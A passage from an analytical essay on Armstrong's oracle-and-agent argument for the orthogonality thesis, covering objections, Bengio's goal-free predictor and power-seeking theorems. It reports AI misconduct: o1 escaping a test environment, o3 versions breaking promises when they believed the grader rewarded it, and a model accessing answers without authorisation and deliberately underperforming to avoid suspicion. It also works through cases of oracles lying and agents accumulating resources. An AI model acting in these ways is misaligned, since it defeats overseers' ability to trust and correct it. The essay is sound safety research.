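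Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem gives Armstrong's point some support. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective. If a superintelligent agent is competent at a wide enough range of tasks, its choices contain the information that an agent with a different goal would need. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate results of its actions doesn't need such a model, so the theorem supports his point only for agents that plan ahead.

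The agent in the theorem already accepts any goal in a large family, and someone who denies orthogonality would say that no superintelligence would do so. A superintelligence with a single final goal would still have many instrumental goals, such as raising money, curing diseases and winning elections, and would probably need a broad model of the world to achieve them. The theorem makes that need plausible but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't give anyone access to the model, because an agent with its own final goal might refuse the bets.

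### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected, in the comments on a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, that the only practical ways to build a superintelligence might severely limit its goals. Developers might have to evolve one, for example, or make software copies of the smartest humans and let the copies modify themselves. Attempts to build oracles and general planners might fail until a superintelligence already existed.

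This could easily be true without affecting whether an agent with goal G is possible. In Dai's scenario, oracles become feasible once there is a superintelligence to help build them, and someone could then attach one to an agent that counts sand. But the first superintelligence might have one of only a few goals, and it might not let anyone build a second one. Armstrong's argument therefore helps predict what the first superintelligence will be like only if oracles come early. Dai also said he knew of no AI researcher who denied the theoretical possibility, and asked who the argument was against if it concerned only that. Armstrong wrote in his draft that it was aimed mainly at philosophers.

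Dai's other, more fundamental objection, made in the comments on the draft, is that an AI might be unable to improve itself beyond some level without "philosophical ability" (roughly, the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise). This ability might also reliably lead an agent that has it to conclude that one particular goal is the right one. If so, every agent above that level would have the same goal.

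Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why anyone would find the idea more convincing than the same claim about mathematical ability. Dai answered that, among the minds we know, those that can use philosophical reasoning to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals, since humans do both and simple programs do neither. He added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might reject every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Armstrong objected that philosophical progress seems to have taught people how to make better decisions given a goal, not how to have better goals, but he accepted that Dai's argument was at least some evidence.

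The pair of oracle and agent is a better reply than any Armstrong gave in that exchange. Even if philosophical ability and a particular goal always go together in a single mind, here the oracle has the ability and the agent has G. The oracle may have worked out that pleasure is the only thing worth pursuing, and would say so if asked, but the malaria agent asks how many people will die. Dai's hypothesis blocks the argument only if philosophical ability would also stop the oracle from answering accurately, in which case it wouldn't be an oracle in Armstrong's sense.

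### Moral truths among the oracle's answers

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligent oracle would presumably know these truths, and an agent that consulted it might learn them and change its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out what this would take. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that does must be compelled to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute all three parts.

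Pairing an oracle with an agent makes the orthogonality thesis harder to deny, because the agent that learns the moral truth has only human-level intelligence. Plenty of people believe that something is wrong and do it anyway. Some agents would change their goals on hearing the oracle's answer, but the thesis needs only one possible agent that wouldn't. Armstrong gives the example of a cruise missile, whose trigger sets off the warhead even though people will die. A program that compares forecasts and picks the highest figure would likewise keep doing so whatever the oracle said about right and wrong.

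A realist could reply that moral truths compel only those who fully understand them, and that only the oracle does. The oracle would then be compelled to act well and might give false forecasts to an agent with a bad goal, so it wouldn't be accurate. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it accepts Armstrong's conclusion that rejecting orthogonality means rejecting oracles.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

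In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that discussions of superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence finds ways to reach a given goal, while general intelligence can also reflect on whether the goal is a good one. They compare the first to a foot soldier, who works out how to follow an order, and the second to a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think that the superintelligence people fear, the kind that could escape human control, would need general intelligence, for which the thesis has little support.

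Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could bribe its opponent. These thoughts already concern things well outside the game, so Müller and Cannon ask why the program would not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could have that thought and reject it. To decide whether another goal would be better, the program needs a standard of comparison, and the only one it has is its current goal. The malaria agent could make this comparison by asking for forecasts of how likely G is if it keeps its goal and how likely G is if it decides to care about road deaths instead. The first probability will nearly always be higher, so the agent keeps its goal. Greater intelligence can also make an agent less likely to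 accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" just means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that something is more important than winning is also false, so the program will reject it.

Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything else, which is part of what the Tall Order denies. Müller and Cannon can also point out that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. Häggström thinks this happens because people don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any.

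Armstrong defines intelligence by results, so his argument is about what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, and they agree with him about that kind. Their objection matters more for choosing which agent consults the oracle. A human official who starts out working against malaria might ask the oracle what would make her life most worthwhile, and take up something else. She and the oracle would be very capable, but they wouldn't have goal G for long. For the argument to work, the human-level agent needs a goal more stable than most people's.

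### Environments in which an agent would change its goal

Even an agent with a clear and stable goal may have good reason to change it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have the $80. In most such cases, the agent expects the change to serve its current goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly see what its goal is.

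How much an agent would change its goal depends on its surroundings. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change. One that faces a few powerful rivals would probably modify its goal somewhat, and a more intelligent agent would see more opportunities to do so. If many equally advanced agents were competing to survive, each would have to give up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally than the others. They might all end up with nearly the same goal, whatever they started with.

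Armstrong's rule for the pair doesn't prevent this. Suppose a donor will double the malaria budget, but only for an agent that really cares about his museum, and he can inspect the agent's code. The oracle forecasts a 60 per cent chance of achieving G if the agent stays as it is and 70 per cent if it comes to care equally about the museum. Under the rule, the agent should change, and G would then no longer be the pair's only goal.

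Miller and colleagues regard such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of orthogonality, which says that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They do not dispute the weak version, which says only that each combination is possible in some environment. Armstrong needs only the weak version, since he claims only that agents with these combinations can exist. But predicting what superintelligent agents will want after a long period of competition requires knowing whether the strong version is true.

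### Whether the argument begs the question

A critic could say that Armstrong assumes what he set out to prove, that intelligence will serve any goal, because an oracle is an intelligence that anyone can use for any purpose. A commenter on his 2012 post made a related complaint, that for someone who thinks superintelligence implies moral conduct, a superintelligence can't abandon morality, just as an oracle can't stop giving correct answers.

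How fair this is depends on what the agent asks. The oracle can answer a forecast question without knowing G, so the premise that forecasting oracles are possible doesn't mention goals. People who expect intelligence to bring morality with it may well accept that a machine could forecast deaths, prices and rainfall better than any human. They would learn from the argument that these two beliefs conflict. For plan questions, the premise is that the oracle can find a brilliant plan for whatever goal the user types in. That is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, and few people who doubt the thesis would grant it.

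When arguing with someone who doubts the thesis, Armstrong therefore has to rely on asking the oracle for forecasts, although the agent and oracle can achieve more together when the oracle writes the plans. Forecasts are enough to show that a great deal of intelligence can serve any goal, even if the pair doesn't outdo the best human at everything.

Arbital considers the objection that the argument proves too much, because similar reasoning would show that some highly intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. An agent with that belief would add up the oracle's forecasts wrongly and choose worse programmes, so the agent and oracle together would be less capable. An agent that wanted more deaths instead of fewer would still add them up correctly.

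### Whether the pair is the kind of agent the thesis is about

The oracle and agent together may satisfy the wording of the thesis without settling what people disagree about, because the goal belongs to the human-level agent and the superintelligent oracle needn't have one. Dai, Müller and Cannon are interested in a single mind that understands the world far better than humans do and can apply that understanding to its own aims. They could accept everything Armstrong says about the pair and still believe that such a mind would converge on a particular goal.

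Armstrong uses "agent" broadly enough to include the pair. Arbital also uses the word very broadly, and argues that if a system can carry out enormous engineering projects, it makes no practical difference whether a philosopher would call it intelligent. This seems right for anyone concerned about what such a system would do, since having the intelligence and the goal in separate machines would not help the people a hostile pair harmed.

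The pair is less convincing as evidence for stronger claims. In Arbital's strong form of the thesis, pursuing an unusual goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, so the agent needn't be complicated or inefficient. In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested testing the thesis by whether a paperclip maximiser could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the gap disappears as agents become more advanced. He thought that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the thesis required only 50 per cent efficiency. A pair that has to put every question into words and wait for a slow agent to decide might not reach 50 per cent.

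Developers could try to remove this disadvantage by training one network to imitate the pair's decisions, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations. If this worked, they would have a single system that behaved as if it had goal G, without the delays. But the imitation would show only that the network makes the same choices as the pair in the cases its developers tested. Dai, Müller and Cannon asked whether such a system would keep pursuing G once it could reflect on its own aims, and the example of the pair doesn't settle that question.

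## Would a superintelligent oracle have goals of its own?

The agent and the oracle together pursue G only if the oracle tells the truth. Suppose the malaria oracle wanted more computers for itself. It could falsely forecast that the best way to halve deaths was to spend a third of the budget on a data centre, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest P(G | a) would build the data centre. The pair might still be very effective at pursuing a goal, but the goal would be getting computers for the oracle. Armstrong sets this problem aside by defining his oracle as accurate. Whether a real system could fit that definition depends largely on whether predicting the world that well requires having goals about it.

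### Why good answers might require goals

People who propose an oracle often say that it wouldn't need goals, because it would only answer questions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that it would need them "in order to decide how to think". A superintelligent oracle has to plan what to learn, choose efficient ways of solving problems, pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones, and perhaps improve its own code. He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Yet someone who says that it is 7:30 has bought a watch and turned their head to look at it, a skill they learned as a baby. He also imagined that an AI with the goal of answering questions could fill the universe with tiny users who ask questions that take little effort to answer.

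Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents also learn and predict better. The methods that let a system choose actions also let it choose which data to study, how long to study them, and when to use outside software or databases. Choosing the data can greatly reduce how many examples a learner needs. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest dose of a drug that works, to the nearest milligram, between 0 and 1,000, and each test gives a clear answer. A researcher who can choose the doses tries 500 first, then 250 or 750, and finishes after about ten tests, while one who has to learn from doses given at random needs about 2,000.

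An oracle whose only ultimate goal was accuracy might still develop other goals as a means to it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that it could try to gain computing power or make people more predictable. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point in a 2025 paper about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. If the malaria agent asked such an oracle every year how many nets the country would buy, the oracle could improve its record by recommending a law that fixed the number.

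Goals might also appear as a side effect of training. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests.

### Selecting calculations and selecting outcomes

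Yudkowsky is surely right that an oracle needs some way to decide what to work on, but a system can choose its calculations well without having any goal about the world outside them. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, examines some lines of play deeply and drops others, but it never tries to obtain a faster computer, because its search considers only chess moves.

This separation may be harder to maintain in an oracle. Its model of the world would include its own hardware and the people who could buy more of it, so a general search for ways to improve an answer could produce a plan to persuade the agent to buy more computers. Developers would have to limit the search to calculations and make sure training didn't reward the system for getting around the limit.

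In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a question-answerer in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. An oracle's answers change the world because people act on them, but so do a hospital thermometer's readings. The thermometer shows 39 degrees if the patient's temperature is 39, however the nurse will respond. A human assistant who badly wanted the patient to get medicine might report 39 when the true figure was 37, and would report 41 on learning that this nurse gives medicine only above 40. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, the assistant is an agent and the thermometer is not, because only the assistant's report depends on how the nurse will respond. An oracle would be safe to consult, however intelligent it was, if it resembled the thermometer in giving the same answer however people would respond.

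### Whether a predictor without goals could be good enough

Branwen argues that agents would predict better than systems that aren't agents. Armstrong can accept this, because his oracle only has to predict far better than people do. It could do that even if an agent with the same computing power predicted better still.

The advantage also shrinks if someone else chooses the data with the predictor's help. In the drug example, the researcher could ask the predictor how likely each dose is to work, then test the dose whose probability is closest to one half. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a separate program proposes experiments, favouring those expected to reduce the predictor's uncertainty most, and people carry them out. The whole arrangement has the goal of learning, but that goal is in a procedure that people can read. It would be slower than a system that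 ran its own experiments, because it has to wait for people.

An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, objects that a system can't discover what causes what from correlations alone and must also take actions or make assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on these would only be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

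A system can learn more from other people's experiments than the critique implies. Records of years when managers chose to spray are misleading, as the earlier example showed, but a predictor can learn without being misled from a trial in which someone else tossed a coin to decide which districts to spray. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues include medical studies and replicated experiments in the data. To predict the effects of a programme that nobody has tried, the predictor would have to combine what it had learned about causes elsewhere. The design relies on the mechanisms behind future events having also operated in the past, which is a safe assumption about mosquitoes but less safe about a society that is changing quickly.

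Bengio has gone further and suggested that his predictor might be more capable than current systems, because its training concentrates on the truth. Wiblin was sceptical, and said AI companies would be putting more money into the idea if this were so. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. He published the mathematics in July 2026, but a full-scale comparison would cost billions of dollars, and his nonprofit had raised about $35 million.

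### Keeping training separate from the world

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered how goals might emerge in such a predictor, and gave several reasons to expect that they wouldn't. The first is that training uses a fixed set of data and changes only the predictor's own parameters. A reinforcement learner gets more reward when it changes its surroundings in the right way, but this predictor has no surroundings to change during training.

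The predictor would also have no memory from one question to the next, so identical questions would get the same answer, whatever anyone had asked in between. This would make it hard for a hidden agent to carry out a plan that takes many steps. The agent might still work out its situation from clues in the question, so users should avoid mentioning the AI where they can.

Each question should also have only one correct answer, because a choice between equally correct answers would leave room for a hidden preference. Both self-fulfilling predictions and contradictory questions create such a choice. The probability of y given x is P(x and y) / P(x), which is 0/0 if x is impossible. If the malaria agent accidentally describes a country that has both exactly 50 districts and exactly 60, no answer counts as an error, and a hidden preference could determine which number the predictor returns. Developers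 would therefore have to detect and reject such questions.

Their last reason is that instructions for a hidden agent would lengthen the theory of the world that the predictor learns, and the predictor gives longer theories a lower prior probability. Each extra bit of description halves that probability, so ten extra bits would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the predictor needs for its forecasts, which would make them less accurate.

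This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a predictor that can forecast what ministers and fraudsters will do already has to model people who plan and deceive. Turning one of those models into something that controls the predictor's answers might require only a fairly short extra description. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

They also admit that dangerous instrumental goals could return if people ask the predictor for plans. *Tools want to become agents* gives one reason to expect this. The best plan for almost any goal uses the user's resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. A planning oracle with no goals of its own might therefore advise the malaria agent to let the oracle run the programme. The advice could be honest, and its danger would come from G and from how the agent had worded the question.

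### Recording who said what

A model can also get goals from its training data. People often write about what they want, so a language model that learns to continue their sentences may also learn to imitate their drives. Training by human approval adds to this. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that training a model to please people means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

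In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that recording most sentences as statements about who said what helps to prevent a predictor from acquiring goals of its own. A greeting such as "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that someone said it. "I would do anything not to die" becomes a statement that a certain patient wrote those words on a certain forum on a certain date. The predictor has to explain why she wrote them, and the hypothesis that she fears death helps, but training does not reward the predictor for talking as she does. Developers would also train the predictor from scratch, because a model that had begun by imitating people might keep some of their drives.

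### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement of the 2026 design is "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers never reward or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. The predictor can still forecast those effects, as long as nothing in its training favours one effect over another.

The rule excludes some practices that look harmless. Suppose two versions of a predictor fit the data equally well, but the second version's published forecasts happen to calm people during an outbreak, which makes the number of clinic visits steadier and easier to predict. If developers released both and kept whichever made smaller errors, they would keep the second. After many rounds, they would have selected a predictor for its influence on the public. Under the rule, they may compare versions only by how well each fits the fixed data. They can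 still record what happened after release and use it to train a later predictor.

Bengio and colleagues give a formal version of the requirement. Let σ be any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If Q is a predictor, σQ is the same predictor with the futures swapped, and the training objective J must give both the same score:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

Their example is a number z that goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the probability that it will go up, and the announcement becomes the true probability as long as it lies between ¼ and ¾. The predictor could therefore push the number almost anywhere and still be right every time. But "up" and "down" are interchangeable here, so a predictor that treats them alike must satisfy

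Q(up from z) = 1 − Q(up from −z)

A predictor could drive the number towards +10 only by announcing more than ½ at both +5 and −5. The condition excludes this because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. It still allows a predictor to drive the number towards 0, by announcing ¼ at +5 and ¾ at −5, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. Few outcomes that matter to people have an exact mirror image, so the informal rule against rewarding consequences probably provides more of the protection.

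### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training that doesn't aim at a dangerous predictor could still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this. The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor wrongly judges harmful answers to be safe. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would, over the whole period of use, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. (If H has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).)

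They then group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks are random, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. The bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead 10¹², the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

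The safety argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot seriously harmed them all. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same general point in his 2025 talk, that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors.

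The assumption of independence matters a great deal because the same network weights produce every answer, so a single flaw, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 had that flaw, R would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative, and they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be far more common if networks can easily make the harmful errors without getting a worse training score. Neither R nor C can be calculated directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

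The argument also assumes that an ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result, and that only one such predictor is in use. Another worry is that a process with goals could form inside the network even though nothing in training rewarded it. The reply is that such a process could do serious harm only by causing the same coordinated mistakes, which would make it equally rare.

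The bound also doesn't cover the kind of failure that matters for Armstrong's argument. It limits harms that require many coordinated false answers, but a single false forecast about the fourth programme would be enough to make the malaria agent lose its best chance of achieving G. The agent would have to rely instead on the separate argument that the predictor becomes accurate given enough data and computing power.

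### Models that learn what the grader wants

Today's oracles are language models, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader to score their outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two outcomes look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

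Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

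| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. In 14 other coding tests, mostly about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also followed the grader's supposed preferences more as training went on, while their response to other people's preferences changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

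The early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone.

They also describe a case closer to an oracle. According to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

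These results are good evidence that training on outcomes can produce a system that is honest only under some conditions. They make it unlikely that developers will get Armstrong's oracle simply by making today's assistants more capable. But we can't infer much from them about a predictor like Bengio's, because the experiments didn't test one and his design leaves out the reward that caused the problem.

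### If prediction needs no goals, and if it does

Many people who accept the orthogonality thesis also accept instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Believing this can seem inconsistent with relying on Armstrong's argument, because if highly capable systems tend to seek power, a superintelligent oracle should too, and it would then have reason to deceive the agent that consults it.

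Suppose first that a system can predict superbly without having goals. Instrumental convergence is about agents that have final goals, so it doesn't apply to this oracle, which has no reason to acquire more computers or avoid being switched off. The oracle answers the malaria agent truthfully, the pair pursues G, and Armstrong's argument holds. The pair does have a final goal, so instrumental convergence may well apply to it, but this would affect how the pair pursued G, not whether it did.

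Now suppose that any system able to predict so well must have a final goal of its own, which we can call K. The oracle would then tell the truth only when that served K. The malaria agent might not notice for years, because most of its questions would have nothing to do with K and the oracle would benefit from being trusted. But eventually the agent would ask a question whose true answer was bad for K, and the oracle would give a false one. The pair might still be a superintelligent agent, but its final goal would be closer to K than to G.

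Armstrong argues that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to conclude that nobody can build an accurate oracle. If nobody can build one anyway, for reasons unrelated to orthogonality, his argument would still be valid but would no longer support the thesis, because someone could accept its conclusion about oracles and still reject orthogonality.

### An oracle that only wants to be right

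An oracle might also fall in between, with answering correctly as its only goal. Such an oracle seems to have no reason to lie, but this depends on exactly what the goal is.

Suppose the oracle wants to give as many correct answers as possible over its lifetime. It expects 10,000 more questions and will get 90 per cent of them right. With a new data centre, it would get 99 per cent right. If it gives a false forecast that persuades the agent to build the data centre, it loses one correct answer and gains about 900, so it lies. This is the usual form of instrumental convergence, although the final goal is accuracy.

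An oracle that cares only about the current decision can also have a reason to mislead. Suppose it wants to minimise its error on the forecasts that people eventually check, where the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the chance of success is p, an honest forecast has an expected error of p(1 − p). The malaria agent asks about the fourth programme, which has a 60 per cent chance of achieving G, and the health workers, who have an 18 per cent chance.

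| The oracle's forecasts | Programme the agent chooses | Expected error on the forecast that people can check | True chance of achieving G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth programme 60%, health workers 18% | Fourth programme | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 60% |
| Fourth programme 10%, health workers 18% | Health workers | 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.15 | 18% |

This oracle prefers the agent to choose actions with predictable results, and a programme that will probably fail is more predictable than one that might well succeed. The oracle therefore does better by lying about the fourth programme. Nobody runs that programme, so nobody discovers the lie, and the forecast that people do check is exactly right.

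The problem disappears if the oracle wants every answer to match its best estimate, whether or not anyone checks it, and wants nothing beyond the answer it is giving now. It gains nothing by saying 10 per cent when it believes 60. It might prefer more computing power before it answers, but a false answer would come too late to help it get any. It could still be able to choose among self-fulfilling predictions, but the agent can mostly avoid these by keeping the forecasts private. An agent that consulted this oracle would pursue G about as effectively as one that consulted an oracle without goals.

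A superintelligent oracle can therefore have a goal and still fit Armstrong's definition. It is less clear how developers would give it exactly this goal. They can check only some of the answers, and the experiments on o3 suggest that a system trained on checked answers may learn the goal of passing the checks instead.

### Which claims conflict

Armstrong's premise is that an accurate superintelligent oracle is possible. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because the oracle could have no final goal, or one that gives it no reason to mislead anyone. It is even compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that an oracle needs goals to think. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming that an oracle was impossible to build, but he thought that giving it the right goal would be a large and difficult technical problem.

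The premise conflicts with the stronger claim that every system able to predict so well would have goals that lead it to deceive the people who consult it. The orthogonality thesis also conflicts with that claim. If more or less any final goal can be combined with high intelligence, then so can the goal of answering the current question truthfully. Someone who accepts the thesis can consistently believe that developers would probably end up with a deceptive oracle, but not that an honest one is impossible.

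Armstrong's argument needs only one superintelligent system that answers truthfully, so it isn't circular, though it may seem to use the orthogonality thesis to obtain the oracle and then the oracle to support the thesis. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could want to count sand may find it easy to believe that one could want to answer questions correctly. The argument uses that belief to show that a superintelligence could want to count sand too.

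## Would the pair seek power?

Even if the oracle is honest and has no goals, the pair still has the goal G. Instrumental convergence can therefore apply to the pair, which can use the oracle's forecasts to find out which means would help most.

### Three goals with the same first step

Suppose three agents of ordinary ability consult the same oracle. One wants to halve malaria deaths in its country, another to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and the third to rebuild a ruined cathedral. Each has ten years and asks about two plans. The direct plan is to start at once with the money and staff it already has, which gives a 30 per cent chance of success. The alternative is to spend four years making money and buying computing power, then use both to pursue the goal. The agent has a 75 per cent chance of raising enough money and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of reaching its goal. If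 it doesn't, it has nothing left to try.

| Deadline | Direct plan | Money and computing power first |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 30% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% |
| Five years | 25% | 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% |

With ten years to go, all three agents start by getting rich. None of them values money or computers for their own sake, because they choose only by comparing the chances of achieving G. A computer that arrived after the deadline would be worth nothing to them. With five years to go, the same agents start working on G directly, because raising the money would leave only one year for the work. Whether an agent gathers resources therefore depends on its situation as well as on having a goal.

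The agent doesn't need to be clever to seek power this way, because raising money first is an obvious idea. Most agents would consider it, and the oracle's forecast would then lead them to choose it.

The agent also has a reason to protect its access to the oracle. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of achieving G if it keeps the oracle and 10 per cent if it loses it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a new government will cancel the contract. Its chance of achieving G is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent. If buying a private copy of the oracle would remove that risk, but the cost would lower its chance to 58 per cent, the agent would buy the copy. It could also ask how to stop the government from cancelling, and an oracle that is honest and has no goals of its own would answer as readily as it would any other question. Bostrom noted that an agent with a good adviser may have little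 reason to become more intelligent. Such an agent would, however, depend more on keeping its adviser.

### Theorems about power-seeking

The example uses invented numbers, so it shows only that such cases are possible. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove something general. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many possible reward functions R:

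POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards.

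Their theorem compares two actions, one of which leaves the agent with every option that the other would, after relabelling the states, and perhaps with more. It assumes that the agent can reach those options only through these two actions. Take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. The action with more options is better under at least as many of the resulting reward functions as the other action is. A related result implies that an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will tend to avoid being stuck in any one state, including shutdown.

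*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and surviving is best in four. If survival led to 99 outcomes instead of two, and all the values were different, dying would be best in only 1 per cent of the possible assignments.

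The 2019 theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and always knows which state it is in, which no real pair would. Turner and Tadepalli show that the decision-maker doesn't need to be optimal, only "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n reshuffled versions that lead to the larger set, and none of these versions overlap, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the Pac-Man case, n is 2.

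The oracle and agent fit this description well. Armstrong's argument for orthogonality relies on the idea that we could replace G with almost any other goal and the pair would pursue the new one just as competently. This flexibility is close to the feature that makes most versions of the pair favour keeping their options open. However, this holds only for outcomes the agent asks about, because an agent can't be redirected to an option it never considers.

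These results use "seeking power" in a weak sense. A program that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, and it survives two-thirds of the time because it survives in two of the three outcomes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others. They also describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, as it was for the agents with a five-year deadline.

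### When power is worth a gamble

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more precise conclusion with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree towards a final outcome and maximises that outcome's expected value. Its power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Tarsney asks what an agent would choose if its goal were random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it prefers.

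If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might extend the range this way, because they help with nearly anything. Free information never narrows the range, because the agent can always ignore it, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to want an oracle.

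But most real choices involve a trade-off. The plan to get rich first costs four years, so it doesn't simply add to what the agent could do before. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with a random goal would choose. His proof uses an example that works with any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, it looks like this:

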